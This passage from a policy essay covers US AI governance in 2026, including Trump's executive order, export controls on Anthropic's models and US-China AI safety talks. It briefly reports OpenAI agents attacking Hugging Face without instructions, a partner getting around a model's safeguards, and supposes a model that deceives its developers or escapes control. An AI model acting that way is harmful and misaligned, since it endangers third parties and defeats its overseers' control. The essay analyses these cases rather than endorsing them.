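Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, without a ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with reviving the order alongside Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that their models were only becoming more powerful and that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Trump approved it after a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone.

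The objection about China, along with any other concerns Trump had, delayed the voluntary scheme by 12 days and cut the early access period for review from 90 days to 30. The rest of the text barely changed. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Even the 90-day version probably would not have helped China much. A company can use a model internally and work on the next one while the government examines it, so a 90-day review would not necessarily have used up America's three-month lead in models. A later release would mainly have cost the company sales, and Chinese developers would have had to wait longer to train their own models on the new model's outputs.

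The published order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), still attributes American leadership partly to the refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was a step in the right direction but worried that the NSA's discretion would let the government "weaponize" the scheme against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

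### A licence by another name

Ten days later the government used export controls, rather than the new scheme, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

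Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Sacks had helped to stop the May order because a voluntary review might turn into licensing. Three weeks later he was defending a licence requirement that took effect within hours. He could say that a specific, demonstrated danger justified stronger action than a general one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis for the requirement plausible. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. It was also in a bitter dispute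 with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials mainly wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism. The administration used such a power without either safeguard. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after what Lutnick described as an evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

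OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation by complying in advance. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" for users, and officials cleared a general release in July. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers.

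Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result de facto licensing. Critics then used the race argument against the administration. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory".

### Guardrails on one condition

By September the people asking for a slower pace included the heads of the leading AI companies. Mok reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in endorsing Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Trump responded the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, without specifying which rules he would accept. He blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)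 reports that he said America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

Trump's tone softened later in the autumn. At the start of October he announced a voluntary AI safety accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). But on 19 November he warned foreign leaders against "robust regulations" that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

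His condition, taken literally, would allow a great deal of regulation, since a rule would fail the test only if America lost its lead and then fell far behind. In practice the condition has no fixed meaning. Trump shelved a voluntary 90-day review to protect the lead, accepted a 30-day one less than two weeks later, and then let his officials take two leading American models off the market. Nobody in the administration has explained how much a safety rule may reduce the lead, or how anyone would measure the reduction.

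### What security arguments protected

Government testing of AI models survived the change of president largely because officials could describe it as national security work. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on security risks and foreign AI systems. It still tested American models, and in 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with frontier developers to test models before release. The institute might well have disappeared along with Biden's AI order if it had continued to talk mainly about loss of control.

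Security arguments have done less to protect the AI companies' own secrets. Biden's memorandum offered developers help against spies, and the June order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". Neither set binding security standards for AI labs, although Leopold Aschenbrenner and others had called theft the most urgent problem.

The measures that survived also cover a narrower set of dangers than the ones they replaced.

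| Measure | What it asks of developers | Main dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Compulsory reports on large training runs and safety tests | A wide range, including weapons and cyberattacks |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Voluntary tests before release | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, malicious acts by the model itself, automated AI development |
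| Trump's order, June 2026 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Advanced hacking abilities |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | A licence before any foreign national uses the models | Use by foreign military intelligence |

Loss of control no longer appears in the last two rows. A test of hacking ability can still identify some of the models that worry safety advocates, because a system that escaped human control would probably need to be good at hacking. But the test measures what a model can do when asked, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so without instructions. A model that deceived its developers but had only ordinary hacking skills would not count as a covered model.

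Justifying the tests as security work also makes them harder for outsiders to check, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. Officials considered a more open arrangement during the summer, when they circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for the companies that build the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Members of Congress introduced their own bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in September that Congress was too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

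## Effects on cooperation with China over AI safety

In 2026 the United States and China began a government dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. American leaders kept calling AI a race, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the year's third summit. Critics of the race framing say it makes such agreements harder to reach, and many also think it misdescribes China's goals.

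### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's published plans give little sign of a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer points out that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a widely useful tool than a machine that surpasses people. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

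Chinese spending fits these plans. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion through funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. A state project to build AGI by the American method would need to gather scarce chips in one place, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to do that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

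Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips also suggests that it is preparing for a long competition. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for H200s as China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent was defending American chip policy at the time, but Nvidia had also described its shipments as limited. If Beijing expected superintelligence within a few years, it would probably take every good chip it could get rather than put self-sufficiency first.

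William Hannas, a former CIA analyst and founding staff member of CSET, and colleagues argued in 2025 that China is pursuing AGI, but by a different route. They described state support for "embodied" AI, which learns from the physical world through sensors and machines, and saw its rollout in Wuhan as a possible path to AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI must be embodied, according to Transformer, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI. If they are right, China's lack of a giant computing cluster is weak evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI.

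On the public evidence, some Chinese companies want to build AGI, while the government mainly wants the rest of the economy to use AI. Jacob Helberg's claim in 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI" was too strong. But the safety argument for chip controls depends less on the Chinese government's intentions than on what Chinese developers can build. A company three months behind the American leaders could produce a dangerous model whether or not its government had asked for one. The evidence about China's aims weakens the case for an American sprint much more, because that case depends on China sprinting too.

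### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on catastrophic risks, calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it could be self-fulfilling. American leaders who believe that China is racing will speed up their own work and cut China off from chips. Chinese leaders may then conclude that AGI must be worth having and that America intends to monopolise it. If they respond with a crash programme, Americans will take it as proof that they were right.

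So far China doesn't seem to have been provoked into a race, at least in public. The 2022 export controls gave it more reason to make its own chips, though it had adopted that goal years earlier. But after four years of controls, and two years after a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, official Chinese interest in AGI still seems tentative. This suggests Beijing is harder to provoke into a race than Ó hÉigeartaigh fears. It could still change course quickly, and America's more dramatic moves, such as treating individual models as security secrets, are only months old.

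### How American race talk sounds in China

In July 2025 Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

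This is a single remark by an unnamed person, who may have found it convenient to blame America. It is still plausible, because opponents of regulation in Washington use China the same way. A Chinese official who wants fewer rules can quote the first line of the Action Plan, just as the campaign against California's SB 1047 warned of a Chinese lead.

Zilan Qian objects to calling export controls "AI safety" because Chinese researchers who hear the phrase mainly from people who want to take away their chips may distrust it when somebody uses it to mean testing or research on controlling AI. Silicon Ranch concedes that the controls hinder engagement "slightly", but notes that foreign organisations have still made some progress with Chinese companies on safety frameworks. It ranks containment combined with engagement first, containment alone second and engagement alone last.

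Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, which asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, got a hostile reception. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The state newspaper Global Times also collected criticism from three Chinese researchers:

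- Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei admitted that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen America's lead.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

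Xiang's complaint, which American critics have also made, identifies the main tension in Amodei's plan. Liu's complaint is more original. If Chinese officials regard Anthropic as part of the American state, they will see its safety proposals as moves in the rivalry, and companies will find it harder to arrange ordinary technical exchanges with each other.

The race framing also makes it riskier for American politicians to support cooperation. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill to call for international cooperation on AI, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Within weeks, Bessent was describing plans for AI talks with Beijing.

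### Agreements from 2023 to 2025

China took part in the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It joined the United States and more than two dozen other governments in signing a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on anyone. American and Chinese officials then held a single round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

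In November 2024, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow and had no means of verification, but it was the first time the two leaders had jointly ruled out a particular use of AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement and the United States refused.

Scientists went further than their governments. Since October 2023 researchers from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series whose participants have included Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These talks show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on the dangers in some detail. The meetings don't bind any company or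 government, and their effect on official policy is difficult to trace.

### The talks and summits of 2026

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the aim was a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). AI was a small part of the visit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the rivalry over technology.

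Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials who supported the talks argued that discussing safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument doesn't rely on goodwill, so someone who thinks of AI purely as a contest could accept it.

The first session took place in New York on the weekend of 19 September, a week after Amodei's essay. It was part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Bessent proposed that the two sides notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and he wanted the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other (Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026)).

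During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both sides had adopted "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI in general (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI" throughout. Trump's later remark that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence is therefore not evidence that Xi is interested in AGI.

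The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but the governments have not said who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that appears in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That danger is real after a year in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company without instructions. If a similar swarm of agents attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick and believable explanation from Washington could matter a great deal.

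Bessent also wanted the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither. By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next session. Trump and Xi discussed the subject themselves in Shenzhen two days later.

The American and Chinese accounts of that meeting differ. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, which would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*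 (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version or the two sides publish a text, the evidence for a military agreement rests on the American account alone.

### Leverage against trust

Supporters of chip controls, including Anthropic, expect a longer American lead to make Beijing more willing to bargain. On the right, Harding's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) urged Trump to preserve America's leverage over technology and not to trade away strategic advantages. Critics expect containment to destroy the trust that an agreement needs. At a Washington roundtable in October 2024, participants with experience of nuclear disarmament warned that treating AI as a security issue could hinder cooperation on it, much as military competition had impeded nuclear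 safety (Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China*).

The dates fit neither view very well.

| Date | American chip policy | Contact with China on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800 | China signs the Bletchley declaration two weeks later |
| November–December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Statement on nuclear weapons about two weeks earlier |
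| May 2026 | H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies reportedly cleared | Agreement to hold government talks |
| September 2026 | Stricter bills before Congress | First session of the talks; agreement on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | New limits on remote access to chips | Talk of "minimum guardrails" three days later |

CFR's *Beyond Taiwan* describes the report about H200 sales in May. Contacts went ahead both when Washington was loosening its controls and when it was tightening them, so the strong claim that containment makes cooperation impossible is wrong. China does sometimes break off talks in protest, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. But it didn't cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the new chip rule, although analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the rule to test the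 improvement in relations.

But the record gives little support to the leverage argument either. China was willing to talk in 2026, when its best public models were only about three months behind, and it agreed to nothing that a country would accept only under pressure. A warning channel and a promise to keep humans in charge would not reduce either country's AI capability, and each country has its own reasons to want them. Inspections of data centres or limits on training would be a much harder test of both theories.

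Trade may explain the timing of the AI talks better than chips. The first AI session was part of a trade negotiation, and the summits also dealt with tariffs, farm goods and rare earths. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says regular negotiations may not build trust but can stop either side from arbitrarily wrecking the truce. The AI talks could work the same way. The United States and the Soviet Union installed their hotline even though they trusted each other very little.

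Better evidence would have to separate the effects of America's lead from those of hostility, since the two usually change together. Chip controls are meant to widen the lead, but they may also raise hostility, the enmity term in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The most useful cases would be those where only one changes. If American developers pulled ahead through a research breakthrough, with no new controls, and China then offered more, that would support the leverage argument. If Washington imposed controls that hardly affected the lead, and China then downgraded the talks or stopped answering technical questions, that would support the argument about trust.

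A rougher test may come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami and Congress may be passing the three chip bills. Another friendly statement would fit either theory, so the most informative sign would be whether officials then agree on which incidents to report and who will answer the call. Researchers could also interview Chinese regulators and compare drafts of safety rules from before and after major American announcements, to help establish whether the participant in Shanghai was describing a common problem or a personal frustration.

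## How much of the race framing safety advocates caused

Executives and defence officials were already describing AI as a contest with China in 2017, two years before safety advocates had much of a presence in Washington. The advocates therefore contributed little to the general race framing. They contributed much more to a narrower idea that spread after ChatGPT appeared, that the United States and China are racing to AGI and the winner will dominate for good.

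### Race talk before 2019

China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, with targets running to 2030, on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017). Some people in the American military and Silicon Valley scoffed at the plan, according to *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Eric Schmidt, who chaired both Google's parent company and a Pentagon advisory board, took it seriously. He told a CNAS conference that November that America's lead would last about five years before China caught up "extremely quickly".

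Schmidt disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it wrong to define AI as a weapon, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). He wanted more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, which would speed America up without holding China back.

Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, agreed with Schmidt and compared the situation to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked America into action. He suggested free education for AI students who would join a reserve corps. Asked whether America would act without another shock, he said, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind" (Breaking Defense, *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now*, 2017). In January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, also compared DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik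 (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026).

Technology companies soon found the story useful. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate to explain how a political research firm, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. A senator asked him what legal changes might prevent a repeat. Zuckerberg accepted that sensitive features such as face recognition should need special consent, but said American companies had to be free to innovate or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Press photographs of his notes showed that he had prepared to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that doing so "strengthens Chinese companies".

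Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* suggests Zuckerberg may have been appealing to Washington's existing fears in the hope of avoiding regulation. Those fears were bipartisan, and the government had already acted on them by blocking the Singapore-based chipmaker Broadcom from buying its American rival Qualcomm and by keeping American carriers from offering Huawei's phones.

OpenAI's early pitch is harder to classify. According to Transformer, the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that they still saw no sign that Beijing had made a major investment of that kind.

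Altman's pitch is the first time in this history that anyone told officials about a race with China to AGI. Bostrom's warnings had helped to inspire OpenAI, Altman's lab, and the lab was seeking public money, so both safety advocates and industry can be blamed for the pitch. But safety advocates already disagreed with one another. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, warned that same year that a US-China race could be disastrous for safety.

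### Defence money and Huawei

Mark Esper, Trump's defence secretary, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he called on technology companies to work with the military on AI. Contractors made the same case. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries would "own AI". The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. This money gives contractors an obvious reason to keep issuing such warnings, though the figures don't establish that the warnings produced it.

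Eric Schmidt's national commission on AI called in 2021 for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Jason Matheny sat on the commission, so safety advocates had some involvement, but they are unlikely to be the reason the Pentagon wanted a bigger budget.

The first Trump administration also acted against Huawei before anyone from CSET had joined the White House. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the 2019 blacklisting was "a humbling experience" for officials, who had promised to hurt the company far more than they did. The tougher rule they issued in 2020 became the Biden administration's main legal tool.

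*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) considers the October 2022 rules the decisive shift in chip policy because they targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. The earlier measures against Huawei, a telecoms company, did not depend on any theory of AGI, so safety advocates could have made a difference mainly to the 2022 rules.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks), a review of the academic and policy literature, attributes the narrative largely to securitisation by state actors and policy pundits, who treat AI as vital to national security. This explanation fits the evidence up to 2021 well.

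### "When the Chips are Down"

The most direct study of who pushed the race story is "When the Chips are Down", by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu summarised it in Transformer in the spring of 2026. The summary covers 2017 to 2026 and draws on testimony, speeches, advertisements, corporate submissions to the government, campaign spending and earlier journalism, along with comments from China specialists. It is a history of who used the story and what they wanted, and it describes three periods:

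- **From 2017 to 2020**, technology companies used the story to resist regulation, and defence companies used it to win a larger role for AI in the military.
- **Under Biden**, concern about AGI became part of the case for containing China. A group that included Schmidt, CSET and RAND appears to have shaped the administration's thinking, and Amodei was a "key player" in promoting these ideas.
- **Under Trump from 2025**, a different set of companies and investors kept the race story but used it to support deregulation and exports.

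The headline of Liu's article, "How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race", simplifies this evidence, because CSET and RAND are not technology companies. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The article mostly blames companies, as a reader might expect given these ties, but it also names the foundation, CSET, RAND and the Horizon fellowship as influences on policy, and it discloses the funding.

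The bigger problem is that this kind of evidence can show who described AI as a race with China and who stood to gain, but not whether those people persuaded officials. A hawkish official might have reached the same view by reading China's plan.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The conclusion doesn't separate safety advocates' share from that of other US actors. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the arms race a "critical asset for US AI firms", but also argues that the people who talk most about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. The second criticism is about helping the industry in general, so it is only indirect evidence of safety advocates' role in the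 China race framing.

### Three tests of causation

Three questions help separate people who caused a belief from people who repeated it. Who made the claim early on? Do officials say they got it from safety advocates? Did the belief persist in the White House after January 2025, when safety advocates lost most of their access there? None of these tests is decisive, because officials can forget where they heard something, and an idea can outlast the influence of the people who introduced it.

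| Claim | Early sources | Do officials trace it to safety advocates? | In the White House after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is a close competitor | Schmidt and Work in 2017, reacting to Beijing's plan | No | Survived |
| AGI is near | AI developers and safety researchers | Not on the record | Lost ground, then partly recovered |
| The first to AGI gains lasting dominance | Safety researchers, by 2013 | Not on the record, though journalists do | Survived mostly as a slogan |
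| The United States must lead | Defence officials and executives in 2017 | No | Survived, with support from both parties |

Safety advocates did little to create the belief that China is close behind the United States in AI. CSET's staff spent years telling Congress that Americans exaggerated Chinese strength. Anthropic later promoted the belief, and in 2026 executives from Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were closing the gap through distillation, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). But by then the quality of Chinese models was already obvious.

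AI safety advocates are hardly needed to explain the demand for American leadership either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects examples from 2025. Joe Biden said in his farewell address that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. In May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Schumer warned that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere", as Lawfare reports. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

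ChatGPT may have done more than safety advocates' papers to persuade officials that AGI is near. Advocates had been predicting something like it for years, but any official could try the chatbot. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out. Some of Trump's advisers were more sceptical.

Yet the president had heard the prediction before he took office. In January 2025 Altman told Trump on a 25-minute call that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, according to three people familiar with the call cited by The Japan Times (2025). Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's AI plans, so he had his own motive to make the prediction, and he didn't need a safety think tank to pass it on. Trump was talking about "super intelligence" by the autumn of 2026, and by then the progress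 of the models alone could explain his interest.

### The idea of lasting dominance

Safety advocates are the most likely source of the idea that the first country to reach AGI will dominate permanently. Their researchers were modelling a race with a single winner in 2013, well before Washington took an interest. Defence contractors didn't need this idea to argue for bigger budgets, since better weapons are worth having even if the advantage is temporary. Transformer reports that "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular ideas in policy circles after ChatGPT. Both phrases come from the safety literature. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that the winner-takes-all view captured policymakers and most think tanks.

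The officials' own statements offer less evidence that safety advocates persuaded them AI could bring permanent dominance. Jake Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring advantages "that America should never surrender to China", but he didn't mention AGI or say who had persuaded him. Chris McGuire and Ben Buchanan have explained the 2022 controls in terms of chips and the Chinese military. Allen credits CSET with great influence, but over chip policy rather than a theory of permanent dominance. The link from safety advocates to that theory therefore rests on vocabulary, timing and the careers of a few officials, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than an official saying so.

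Events in 2025 support the link. Trump still says that whoever wins AI wins, but his government has not acted as if one decisive victory were at stake. In January 2026 it formally eased the rules on selling H200-class chips to China, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). If safety advocates and their allies had been the main people keeping the theory of a decisive victory alive in the White House, we would expect this policy change after they left.

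But other people left too. Trump fired David Feith, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and later closed his whole directorate. The Commerce Department's export control bureau lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. Officials also began to use controls to bargain with Beijing. In May 2025 they restricted sales of chip design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, then lifted the restrictions in July after Beijing resumed some exports. Meanwhile, Nvidia's chief executive was lobbying the president in person. Strict chip controls might have weakened under these conditions even if no safety advocate had ever worked in Washington.

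### What Washington would have believed anyway

Without safety advocates, American politicians would almost certainly still talk about an AI race with China, and companies would still use it to ask for contracts and lighter rules. Washington would probably have tightened its limits on chipmaking tools, as the Pentagon and many in Congress wanted. The ban on selling advanced AI chips to any Chinese buyer, imposed a month before ChatGPT's release, seems much less likely to have happened without them. The ban depended on officials who were already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, and several of them had come from a think tank that a safety funder had created.

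Safety advocates' share of the blame for the AGI race depends heavily on whether OpenAI and Anthropic count among them. If the two companies are counted as industry, the safety movement is responsible only for the theory itself and for the think tanks and fellowships that helped spread it. Industry also had more opportunities to be heard in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the AI hearings a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

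Several of the fiercest opponents of the AGI race, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Max Tegmark, also come from the safety movement. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Those companies would have had a motive to invoke Chinese AGI even without a safety movement. Altman was describing a Chinese AGI project to intelligence officials before CSET existed, so officials in Washington would probably have heard about a race with China anyway, though perhaps later and with less theory behind it.
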